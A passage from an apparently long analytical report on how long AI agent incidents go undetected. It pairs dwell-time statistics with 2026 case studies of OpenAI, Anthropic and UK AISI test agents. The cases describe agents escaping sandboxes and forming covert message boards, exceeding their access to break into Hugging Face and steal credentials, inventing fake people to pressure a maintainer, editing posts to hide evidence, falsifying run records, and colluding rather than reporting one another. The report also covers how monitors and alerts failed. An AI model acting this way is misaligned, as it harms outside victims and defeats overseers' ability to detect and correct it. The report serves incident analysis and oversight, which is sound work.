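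A modest number of undiscovered intrusions can raise the median a lot. The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2024 cases was 11 days, and 62.7% of the cases lasted 30 days or less. Suppose that for every 80 intrusions like these, another 20 were never found. The median for all 100 would be the time by which victims had learned of 50. Those 50 are 62.5% of the 80 that were found, so the median would be about 30 days. If 30 of every 100 were never found, the median would be between one and six months. If more than half were never found, the median would be undefined.

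Even after an AI incident is discovered, it may not reach a public database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel with four stages: somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The biases at each stage multiply, so if a sudden, dramatic incident is twice as likely as a slow one to get through each stage, it is 16 times as likely to reach a public database.

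### Incidents that nobody has found yet

*Right truncation* is the bias that results when a study can count only incidents that have already come to light, and so misses long ones. Statisticians developed much of the theory in the 1980s and early 1990s for the AIDS epidemic, according to *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021). One problem was estimating how long AIDS took to appear after a contaminated blood transfusion. Researchers could identify only the patients who fell ill before the study ended, so their samples contained too many short incubation periods, as *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* explains.

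The same thing would happen to a company that started a register of agent incidents and reviewed it after 90 days. Suppose incidents begin at an even rate over the 90 days, and each undetected incident has about a 1% chance of being detected on any given day, however long it has already run. The *hazard rate*, the chance of detection per unit of time, is then constant at 0.01 per day, so detection times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 days and a median of 69.

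An incident that takes 9 days to detect gets into the register if it began in the first 81 days, so the register includes 90% of such incidents. One that takes 81 days has to begin in the first 9 days, so the register includes only 10% of those. It can't include any that take more than 90 days. In general, an incident that takes *t* days has a chance of 1 − *t*/90 of being in the register. If *f*(*t*) is the true density of detection times, the density among registered incidents is therefore proportional to *f*(*t*)(1 − *t*/90):

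*g*(*t*) = *f*(*t*)(1 − *t*/90) / 0.34, for *t* between 0 and 90

The 0.34 is the share of all incidents that the company detects in time, about a third, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The detected incidents have a median dwell time of 21 days and a mean of 26, compared with 69 and 100 for all incidents, but nothing in the company's register would look wrong.

The bias shrinks as the register gets older:

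| Age of the register | Share of incidents detected | Median of those detected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14% | 8 days |
| 90 days | 34% | 21 days |
| 1 year | 73% | 50 days |
| 3 years | 91% | 63 days |
| No limit | 100% | 69 days |

The problem is therefore worst for a new kind of incident. If an agent began misbehaving in July 2026 and goes unnoticed for a year, it can't appear in any figures before July 2027. Until then, the published cases will disproportionately involve agents caught quickly.

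The bias is worse when incidents are increasing, because more of them are recent and have had little time to come to light. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that ignoring right truncation in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays can make the estimated mean up to 50% too low. In their example from early 2020, correcting for truncation raised the estimated mean incubation period for Covid from 3.49 days to 4.69, and the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

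Mandiant's annual figures mostly avoid right truncation because the firm groups cases by the year it investigated them, not the year of the break-in, so an intrusion that began five years earlier can still appear. But growth in the number of incidents distorts this kind of figure too. Suppose the number of new incidents doubles every 90 days in the same example. An incident discovered today after 90 days began when incidents were half as common, so there are fewer old ones to discover. The median among each day's discoveries would be 39 days instead of 69. Charniga and colleagues call this *dynamical bias*. The bias reverses when incidents become rarer, because old cases then make up more of the discoveries.

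### Cases that reach an investigator

A company that catches an intruder within the hour may not need outside help, and one that never notices has no reason to ask for it, so an investigation firm's dwell-time figures leave out intrusions of both kinds. Suppose victims catch 60 of 100 intrusions within a day, catch 30 after about a month and never find the other 10. If victims hire the firm for 6 of the 60 and 24 of the 30, it sees 30 cases, 24 of which lasted about a month. The firm would correctly report a median of about a month, although most of the 100 intrusions lasted a day or less.

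Real data suggest that this effect can be very large. California requires organisations to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information is breached, and to report breaches that affect more than 500 residents to the state's Attorney General. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, collected 2,123 of these reports from 2012 to 2020. The median time from breach to identification was 20 days and the mean was 101.8. The yearly medians look nothing like Mandiant's:

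| Year | Mandiant's cases | California reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 205 days | 5.5 days |
| 2015 | 146 | 35 |
| 2018 | 78 | 36 |
| 2020 | 24 | 21 |

Mandiant counts targeted attacks, while the California reports cover breaches of personal data in general, so neither column is wrong. But as an estimate for companies that lost personal data, Mandiant's 2014 median would have been off by a factor of about 37. The California medians show no clear trend, so the improvement in Mandiant's figures may have been largely confined to the kinds of intrusion Mandiant is hired to investigate.

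The price of an investigation affects which victims hire investigators. Sophos's recorded attempts at business email compromise, in which criminals misuse a company's email accounts, quadrupled from the year before. Sophos suspects the main reason was a new service that let customers hire its investigators by the hour, which made small investigations affordable.

Dwell-time figures also leave out cases that investigators can't date. Of the California reports, 36.65% were missing the date of the breach or the date it was identified. Dates may be missing more often for AI incidents, since *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found a start date for the harm in only 4,276 of 9,001 incident records. The undated cases could well be longer than the others, because the logs needed to date a long intrusion are more likely to have expired.

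Most agent incidents that outsiders can study have passed through one more filter, which is somebody's decision to publish. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public reports about agent failures, found that much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and autonomy among its 336 main records tracked the type of disclosure. It therefore warns against treating them as rates of failure in deployed agents. (Its authors' employer sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.)

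A legal duty to report can greatly increase the number of breaches that get reported. When Australia made breach notification mandatory, notifications rose by 712% in a year (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023, *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*). Unless breaches themselves became much more common that year, the voluntary scheme had been receiving only about one in eight of the reports that a mandatory one would have.

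*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for self-driving cars, between a database built from press coverage and the collision reports that companies testing such cars in California must file within ten days. The press database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the official reports had up to 22. The two series were barely correlated (0.123). Shifting one of them by up to six months did not produce a significant match, so the main reason for the difference was that most of the collisions never became news, not that they were reported late.

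### The same defenders, a different median

A change in the mix of cases, like the one that helped raise Mandiant's median in 2025, can move a median on its own. Suppose an investigation firm handles only ransomware and espionage, and victims are as good at detecting each this year as they were last year. Last year the firm's cases were half ransomware and half espionage, and this year they are 30% ransomware and 70% espionage.

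| | Discovered within 14 days | Discovered within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, both years | 80% | 92% |
| Espionage, both years | 20% | 32% |
| All cases last year | 50% | 62% |
| All cases this year | 38% | 50% |

The median has risen from 14 days to 30, even though no defender has become slower. If the firm published only the overall median, readers would probably conclude that detection had got worse.

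The firm could prevent this by publishing a median for each type of case, or by recalculating this year's median with last year's mix of case types, which would give 14 days again in the example. Both methods need enough cases of each type and a sensible choice of types. If "espionage" covered both quick thefts and years of eavesdropping, a shift between those two would distort the espionage median in the same way.

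Agent incidents will probably vary widely in how easy they are to notice. A user may notice within minutes that a coding agent has deleted the wrong folder, but nobody may ever notice that it has read files it should not have. If companies deployed many more coding agents and folder deletions became more common, the median detection latency would fall even if the silent cases were as hard to detect as before.

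### What a statistical correction can recover

The standard correction for right truncation takes account of how much time each incident had to come to light. If an incident began on day *x* of the 90-day register and took *t* days to detect, the model replaces *f*(*t*) with

*f*(*t*) / *F*(90 − *x*)

where *F*(90 − *x*) is the probability of detection within the 90 − *x* days that remained. An incident that began on day 80 had only ten days. With a true mean of 100 days, the chance of detecting it in that time is about 10%, so each such incident in the register represents about ten that occurred. The analyst doesn't know the true mean, but can look for the value that makes the whole set of detection times most likely. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* sets out the same correction for drug side effects, and calls the estimate that leaves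 it out naive. For the 90-day register, the naive estimate of the mean would be 26 days.

The correction is much less reliable when the record is short. Seaman and colleagues tried several versions of it on data from 304 people in England who had died with Covid by 5 April 2020. The mean time from first symptoms to death in the sample was 7.1 days, while one family of models gave corrected means of 19 to 36 days. In the sample, 2% of people lived more than 30 days after their first symptoms, but corrected estimates of that share ranged from 21% to 88%, depending on the model and the fitting method.

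Collecting more cases narrows the estimate slowly. Even if the company in the 90-day example had detected 100 incidents and knew they had begun at an even rate, a 95% confidence interval for the mean detection time would run from about 50 days to many years. With 20 incidents, the company could not rule out a detection rate of zero. A 90-day record contains no delays longer than 90 days, so any estimate of longer delays depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Seaman and colleagues stress that a good fit to the observed delays is no evidence that the model is right about longer ones.

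The correction also cannot account for incidents that are never discovered. If the company had ten times as many incidents and nine in ten of them were undetectable, its register would look the same.

Corrections work better when there is a long history to learn from. Avanzi and colleagues studied breach reports to the authorities in eight American states, where organisations had reported at least 80% of breaches within a year. They used the pace of reporting for earlier quarters to estimate how many breaches were still unreported. For example, if half of all reports usually arrive within six months, and 30 have arrived for a quarter that ended six months ago, the likely total is 60. In the raw counts, breaches appeared to become less frequent after 2020, but they became more frequent once the researchers added the estimated unreported breaches.

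An analyst also has to choose between two corrections. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by when they began and correcting for right truncation. The alternative is to group them by when they were discovered and correct for growth. Applying both corrections makes the delays look too long.

### Planted incidents and complete archives

An operator can avoid much of this by staging incidents itself. Mandiant advises companies to have a *red team*, a group of friendly testers, imitate current attack techniques and to measure how long security staff take to detect and respond. An operator of AI agents could do the same by having an agent perform a harmless but unauthorised act at a time only the testers know.

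Testers who plant incidents know about the ones nobody detects. If staff detect 12 of 20 planted incidents within 30 days, the other 8 stay in the data as "longer than 30 days". Statisticians call this *right censoring*. It is much easier to handle than right truncation, which leaves undetected incidents out of the data entirely. In this example, the testers can still find the median detection time because staff detected more than half of the incidents.

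Planted incidents measure only how well staff detect the misbehaviour that testers thought to plant. Planted acts may be more conspicuous than real misbehaviour, and staff who expect a test may be unusually alert. A small number of planted incidents also provides little evidence about rare failures. If staff detected all 20 planted incidents within a day, up to 14% of such incidents could still take longer to detect, at the usual 95% confidence level.

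The closest thing to a census is a review of a complete archive. *TARDIS*, by Kasturi, Sun and colleagues, did this for websites, using nightly backups of 306,830 sites from the backup company CodeGuard that covered about 1,900 days up to May 2019. Their software compared each night's files with those of earlier nights and looked for signs of an attack, such as program code disguised as an icon or a sudden jump in the number of files. It found attacks on 20,591 sites, or 6.7%. The attacks had lasted between 6 and 1,694 days, with a median of between 40 and 100 days, and some had gone undetected until the study.

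That median is several times as long as Mandiant's recent medians, though small websites have weaker defences than most of Mandiant's clients. The backups also showed that site owners acted on only 31% of correct alerts, and that only a third of those who acted restored a version from before the attack.

Even this archive has limits. All the sites belonged to customers of one company, and a nightly copy can miss something that appears and disappears within a day. The software searched for the kind of slow, multi-stage attack that the researchers had first seen on 70 hacked sites, so it may have missed other kinds. It also measured how long the attacks persisted, which is not quite the same as how long the owners took to learn of them.

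Operators can review agents' past activity in a similar way if they store transcripts. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching 141,006 past runs. The result depends on whether the operator kept every transcript and how many incidents the reviewer overlooks. Operators can estimate how many are overlooked by planting known incidents in the archive. If the review finds 40 of 50 planted incidents, it is missing about one in five. If it also finds 8 real incidents, the best estimate is that the archive contains 10, or more if real incidents are harder to recognise than planted ones.

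## How long did OpenAI take to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face?

OpenAI took nine days. Its agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July 2026, and the company worked out on 20 July that they were behind the break-in. But the agents had been getting round the limits on their internet access since May, and some OpenAI staff had noticed. The delay is 12, 55 or 69 days if counted from earlier points.

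This incident has a more detailed public record than any other agent incident. OpenAI published a timeline with times to the minute, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from the victim's side. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt analysed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

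### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The agents got software from Artifactory, an internal package store, and many runs shared one login for it. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes gradually became a message board. The agents did this with the login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

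By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The next day a security tool flagged a *port sweep*, in which a program tries many connections on a network to see which ones are open. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

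So the test continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and WIRED points out that the company has not explained the delay. 4 July was a Saturday and a US public holiday, which may have contributed. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

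The repair lasted less than two days. The replacement came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it at 00:06 on 8 July. By that afternoon they had a new message board. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July an agent first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and by 16:07 an agent was running its own commands there.

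Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

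On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with Artifactory, and investigators linked the activity to ExploitGym. They then found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored with another company, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

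### From 0 to 69 days, depending on the clock

The table gives the number of days from five possible starting points to five moments when people at OpenAI learned something important.

| Start of the clock | 26 May: a team sees the board | 27 June: port-sweep alert | 5 July: responders find the Artifactory compromise | 19 July: second security alert | 20 July: link to Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
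| 12 May: first message between agents | 14 | 46 | 54 | 68 | 69 |
| 26 May: first internet access through Artifactory | 0 | 32 | 40 | 54 | 55 |
| 26 June: administrator access to Artifactory | – | 1 | 9 | 23 | 24 |
| 8 July: internet access after the repair | – | – | – | 11 | 12 |
| 11 July: first confidential data from Hugging Face | – | – | – | 8 | 9 |

For Hugging Face, the relevant figure is nine days, the time between the break-in and OpenAI learning of it. The 12-day figure starts when the agents escaped the repaired sandbox and reached the internet. They had already gained internet access six weeks before that.

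The 69-day figure covers the behaviour that led to the break-in, but its starting point, the first note in Artifactory, is debatable. An agent wrote the note to request a missing file, using a login that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had not intended agents in separate sandboxes to communicate, but it is hard to say whether one note counts as an unauthorised act. The internet access of 26 May is a clearer starting point, because OpenAI describes such access as disallowed. Counting from then gives 55 days. If failed attempts also count, the period starts on 8 May, when an agent tried to get round its internet block through Artifactory, and lasts 73 days.

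The measured latency also depends on how far back investigators look. The earliest file OpenAI found that an agent had written to Artifactory dates from 20 April, 91 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, though writing a file is hardly misbehaviour in itself. With only 30 days of records, OpenAI would have missed the first message and the first internet access, and could have calculated a latency of about a month at most.

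The end of the dwell time is just as hard to determine, because it depends on who counts as the responsible people. The team that saw the message board in May understood at least part of what was happening. The responders in June knew which test the agents were taking and roughly what the agents were doing. If either group counts, OpenAI noticed the problem long before the break-in and failed to act on it.

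There is also a good case for 5 July, because by then responders knew somebody had taken control of Artifactory, and they revoked the agents' credentials. But OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, which suggests it thought it had fixed a software flaw and did not yet see the agents as a continuing problem.

The interval used in a forecast has to start and end at the points the question asks about. The nine days are a fair data point for how long an outside victim might wait before the operator finds out. Forecasting how long agents can misbehave before their operator takes it seriously requires a different interval, which here was about eight to ten weeks. An incident database that recorded only the nine days would also omit that OpenAI's staff had a first signal 46 days before the break-in.

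The compromise of Artifactory in June also took nine days to discover, and the discovery was partly luck. Responders found the unauthorised account because the agents had overloaded the service. Agents that used Artifactory less heavily might have kept their administrator access for much longer.

### Hugging Face cut the agents off in two and a half days

The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's network, according to *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The two companies' records match this figure if the count starts when the agents first accessed confidential data, at 04:38 on 11 July. The last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Counting from the first command on a Hugging Face server gives 46 hours.

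These figures measure the time until containment, so detection must have come a little sooner. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The break-in had begun on Saturday 11 July.

This was fast by the standards of human intrusions. In Mandiant's data for 2025, victims who discovered an intrusion themselves took a median of 9 days to do so. But the agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers by 22:43 on the Saturday, less than seven hours after their first command, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face later recovered records of 12,699 actions from the three days of the break-in, and 91% of them took place before Monday. A security team would have had to react within hours, on a Saturday night, to prevent most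 of these actions.

The damage was limited, probably because the agents had narrow goals. According to Hugging Face's report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appear to relate to their tests. They also took working credentials and four private code repositories. An intruder that wanted to destroy or sell data could have done far more harm with the same access over the same weekend.

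Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it and had already contained the attack, but it did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI, which operated them, was unaware of the incident. After the public disclosure, OpenAI took another four days to connect the attack to its own agents.

OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the break-in. The alert of 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators happened to find Hugging Face's credentials while looking into that attack. Without the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the agents. Hugging Face did have useful evidence, since it told OpenAI on 20 July that it had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation.

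This makes the case hard to place in Mandiant's categories. OpenAI discovered the attack on its own systems through an internal alert. It learned of the Hugging Face break-in from an outside announcement, and understood that its agents were responsible only after the two companies compared evidence. For Hugging Face, detection was internal throughout.

### What the agents did in the meantime

The number of agents involved grew while nobody intervened, whereas a human intruder who goes unnoticed for a week is usually still one person or one team. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 8 July. More than 50 of them found the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

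More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon took part in it. Their transcripts show that they recognised the attack as outside their task but wanted to help the other agents. That makes it less likely that agents would report one another without being told to.

The agents' work was also very uneven. The 17,613 actions that Hugging Face recovered date from 9 to 13 July and include those from the two days the agents spent preparing outside its network.

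| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

On 10 July, the agents found the logins they used to get in. That was the quietest full day, just before the busiest, so a monitor that checked only for a high volume of activity would have reported little.

A delay of a few hours was harmful at OpenAI too, where most of the serious damage that the company lists for 19 July came after that day's alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took full control of one of the underlying machines and created a new administrator account, which responders did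 not delete until 00:55 the next day.

The model kept running after the tests stopped. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Measured to that last shutdown, containment took ten days from the alert.

The longer delay may have changed the agents themselves. The research model behind most of the attack was in training during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. In some training runs, agents received rewards after getting round their restrictions, and a reward makes a model more likely to repeat what it did. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as training went on. This suggests that slow detection can cause a harm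 with no close equivalent among human intruders, because every copy of a model inherits what the model learned while nobody was checking. The review does not prove that noticing the problem in May would have prevented the July attack.

Some of these numbers are inexact. Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, mostly from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. The companies also disagree about when the agents took over that server. Hugging Face's logs show them running commands there at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first such command to 08:30. This gap of four and a half hours hardly affects a latency of nine days, but it would be a large error in a latency of a few hours.

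Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, and nearly all the transcripts they examined date from 7 July or later. OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though they say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. Their data lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and they had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also tried to falsify the records of their own runs.

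Outside researchers know fairly well what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but the dates that determine how long OpenAI took to notice come mainly from OpenAI itself. The company has an obvious interest in looking good, but it volunteered the observation in May and the decision in June, both of which make it look worse.

### Why the warnings did not lead to recognition

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the earlier signals. "Failed to act on" fits better than "missed". By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, people at OpenAI had most of the facts they needed. They had seen agents reach the internet without permission, write to each other through Artifactory and use it to move around the network.

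OpenAI's staff seem to have judged each signal separately. In June, the responders had to decide whether to stop a hacking test because of a port sweep. OpenAI's report does not explain why they let the test run, but the alert may have seemed easy to explain. The agents had been assigned to attack software, so an alert about attacks on software might have looked like a sign that the test was working. Société Générale's staff had a similar problem with Kerviel, who always had a plausible explanation for his trades. One alert is not enough to tell a working test from one that has escaped its limits, so comparing the port sweep with what the internal team had seen in May would have been more informative than judging it alone.

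The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents could have made that comparison, but when OpenAI repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, they did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said he and his colleagues were unaware of the agents' covert communication at that point. WIRED asked why the employees who did know had not told them, and a spokesperson replied only that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

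OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and stopped giving new runs the shared login. But nobody in charge was treating communication between agents as a danger, so the tests restarted with agents that still tried to find one another and soon discovered another way to do it.

Better communication might not have prevented the break-in. The agents escaped in July through a flaw in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, so no ordinary update would have closed it. But if leaders had known in early July that agents had been sharing ways to reach the internet since May, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests paused. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

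OpenAI could also have noticed from the transcripts, since many agents described what they were doing quite openly in their reasoning. It already used automated monitors to read agents' reasoning, but mainly when its staff used agents for coding, and much less in training and tests. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, and says that the extended version would have raised the alarm before the break-in.

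An operator without enough reviewers to read every transcript could have started with the agents that were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Sending long, unsuccessful runs to a reviewer would have helped find the right transcripts, although OpenAI discovered this pattern only afterwards.

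OpenAI's planned changes to its incident response more directly address the failure to escalate. The company is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must report, including unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs. It also intends to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can pause a test. Rules like these would have required the team that saw the message board in May to report it. They might not have changed the decision in June, when responders investigated the activity and judged it acceptable.

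Hugging Face had a similar problem on a shorter timescale. According to noze, several of the company's security systems picked up signs of the intrusion while it was happening, but they did not rank the alerts high enough, and nobody connected them in time. In its first account, Hugging Face credited AI with finding the attack, because a language model that sorts its security alerts helped link the signals. Both accounts can be true if the model helped link them only after the agents had done most of their work.

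AI also shortened the investigation. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face says it then did in hours what would normally take days.

The break-in at Hugging Face fell on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, the last at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Neither company has said how much this slowed its response, but agents keep working through the weekend, when experienced staff may not be available to judge an alert.

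## How long did other agent incidents take to come to light?

The known delays range from about three days to about four months. A network alert exposed misbehaving agents in a UK government test within days, while Anthropic did not discover the earliest of its three incidents for 12 to 16 weeks. People found most of the other cases only because the Hugging Face break-in prompted them to look.

### Anthropic found its incidents a day after it started looking

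Anthropic began searching its old test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. When it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not give the day. It went unnoticed for between 85 days (if it happened on 30 April) and 114 days (if it happened on 1 April), or about 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic gave no separate dates for the other two incidents, but neither can have gone unnoticed for longer than the earliest one.

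Nearly all of this time passed before anyone looked. If Anthropic had run the same search every week, it would probably have found each incident within about eight days. If OpenAI had not disclosed what happened with Hugging Face, the search might have started much later, and the same incidents would have taken longer to find.

The transcripts contained plain evidence from the start. The three incidents involved six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's system was real, but nobody was reading it.

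Reading a random sample of transcripts would hardly have helped. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 100 transcripts a day would need about 235 days on average to find one. Anthropic found them quickly because it knew to search for signs of internet access in tests that should have had none. It says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. These tests ran without the monitoring it normally applies to released models.

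The two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so their dwell time lasted until Anthropic told them on 27 July. When Anthropic published its account three days later, it was still trying to reach the third victim, whose dwell time therefore had no end date yet.

PyPI was the exception, since its automatic defences removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour. But the removal did not alert Anthropic, which did not discover that its agent was misbehaving until the July review.

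In another of the incidents, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later stopped by itself after concluding that the target was real. That limited the harm, but live alerts soon had no activity left to catch, and what had happened could then be discovered only from stored records.

### A network alert exposed a UK test within days

An incident in the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came to light much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's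 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. It kept this up for 34 hours, according to Red Sky Alliance.

The unauthorised activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Detection took between two and three and a half days, depending on what time on Saturday the activity began.

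AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. Nine days earlier, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests after its own alert.

AISI was somewhat lucky to get an alert. The agent had turned to Tor because GitHub restricted some of its traffic, and AISI's general security monitoring happened to treat Tor as suspicious. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself, and it says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. An agent that attacked the same project over an ordinary connection might have continued until somebody read its transcript.

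People outside AISI had probably noticed something before the alert. A maintainer refused the code, and when somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. AISI shut the agent down within an hour of the alert, so that exchange almost certainly came first. But the accounts were fake, so anyone suspicious had no obvious way to tell whose agent it was or whom to warn.

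Even this short delay let the problem spread from one run to another. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed, and may find cases that went unnoticed for longer.

### A moderator took OpenAI's agents for spam

OpenAI's agents also used public wikis as message boards in the spring of 2026. These agents were working on web research tasks with a time limit, and they left answers for one another. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates from an investigation by outside researchers:

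| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on a wiki's practice page |
| 24 May | They start posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for programmers |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and deletes the posts as spam |
| 16 June | Agents begin a week in which they make about 13,000 edits |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

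The moderator noticed the posts nine days after they began on DSEWiki. This was a first signal, but the moderator did not recognize a misbehaving AI agent, because a list of links on an old public wiki doesn't suggest one. According to Reuters, the researchers found more than 15,000 edits in all, so most came after the moderator had started deleting posts.

OpenAI has not disclosed when it understood what its agents were doing. The activity stopped on 22 June, and Willison presumes this was because OpenAI shut the agents down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes that the company knew before the Hugging Face break-in, citing visits to the wiki from OpenAI's addresses just before the activity ended. If OpenAI found out around 22 June, detection took about six weeks from the first test links.

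This is fairly good circumstantial evidence, but the agents could also have stopped because their training run ended. The later burst of edits suggests any shutdown in June was incomplete. Two unnamed sources in the Reuters story that Willison quotes said only that, as of 4 September, OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". If that meant mid-August, the latency was about 14 weeks. OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, according to Fortune (2026).

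The public learned of the incident from people with no connection to OpenAI or the wiki. After the Hugging Face break-in, a group that included Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale searched the internet for traces of AI agents. They asked a language model what kinds of public site agents might be able to write to, then checked its suggestions. In late August they found the German wiki, where the evidence had been public from the start. They published on 4 September, 116 days after the first test links.

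Once other people knew what to look for, they found more sites quickly. Volunteers were still finding new ones a week later, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September the count had grown by 12 websites, and Fortune (2026) quotes one of the original researchers as saying that some of the new activity predated the period covered in their report. The activity may therefore have started before 11 May, which would make every latency calculated from that date too short.

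### Two victims that learned months later

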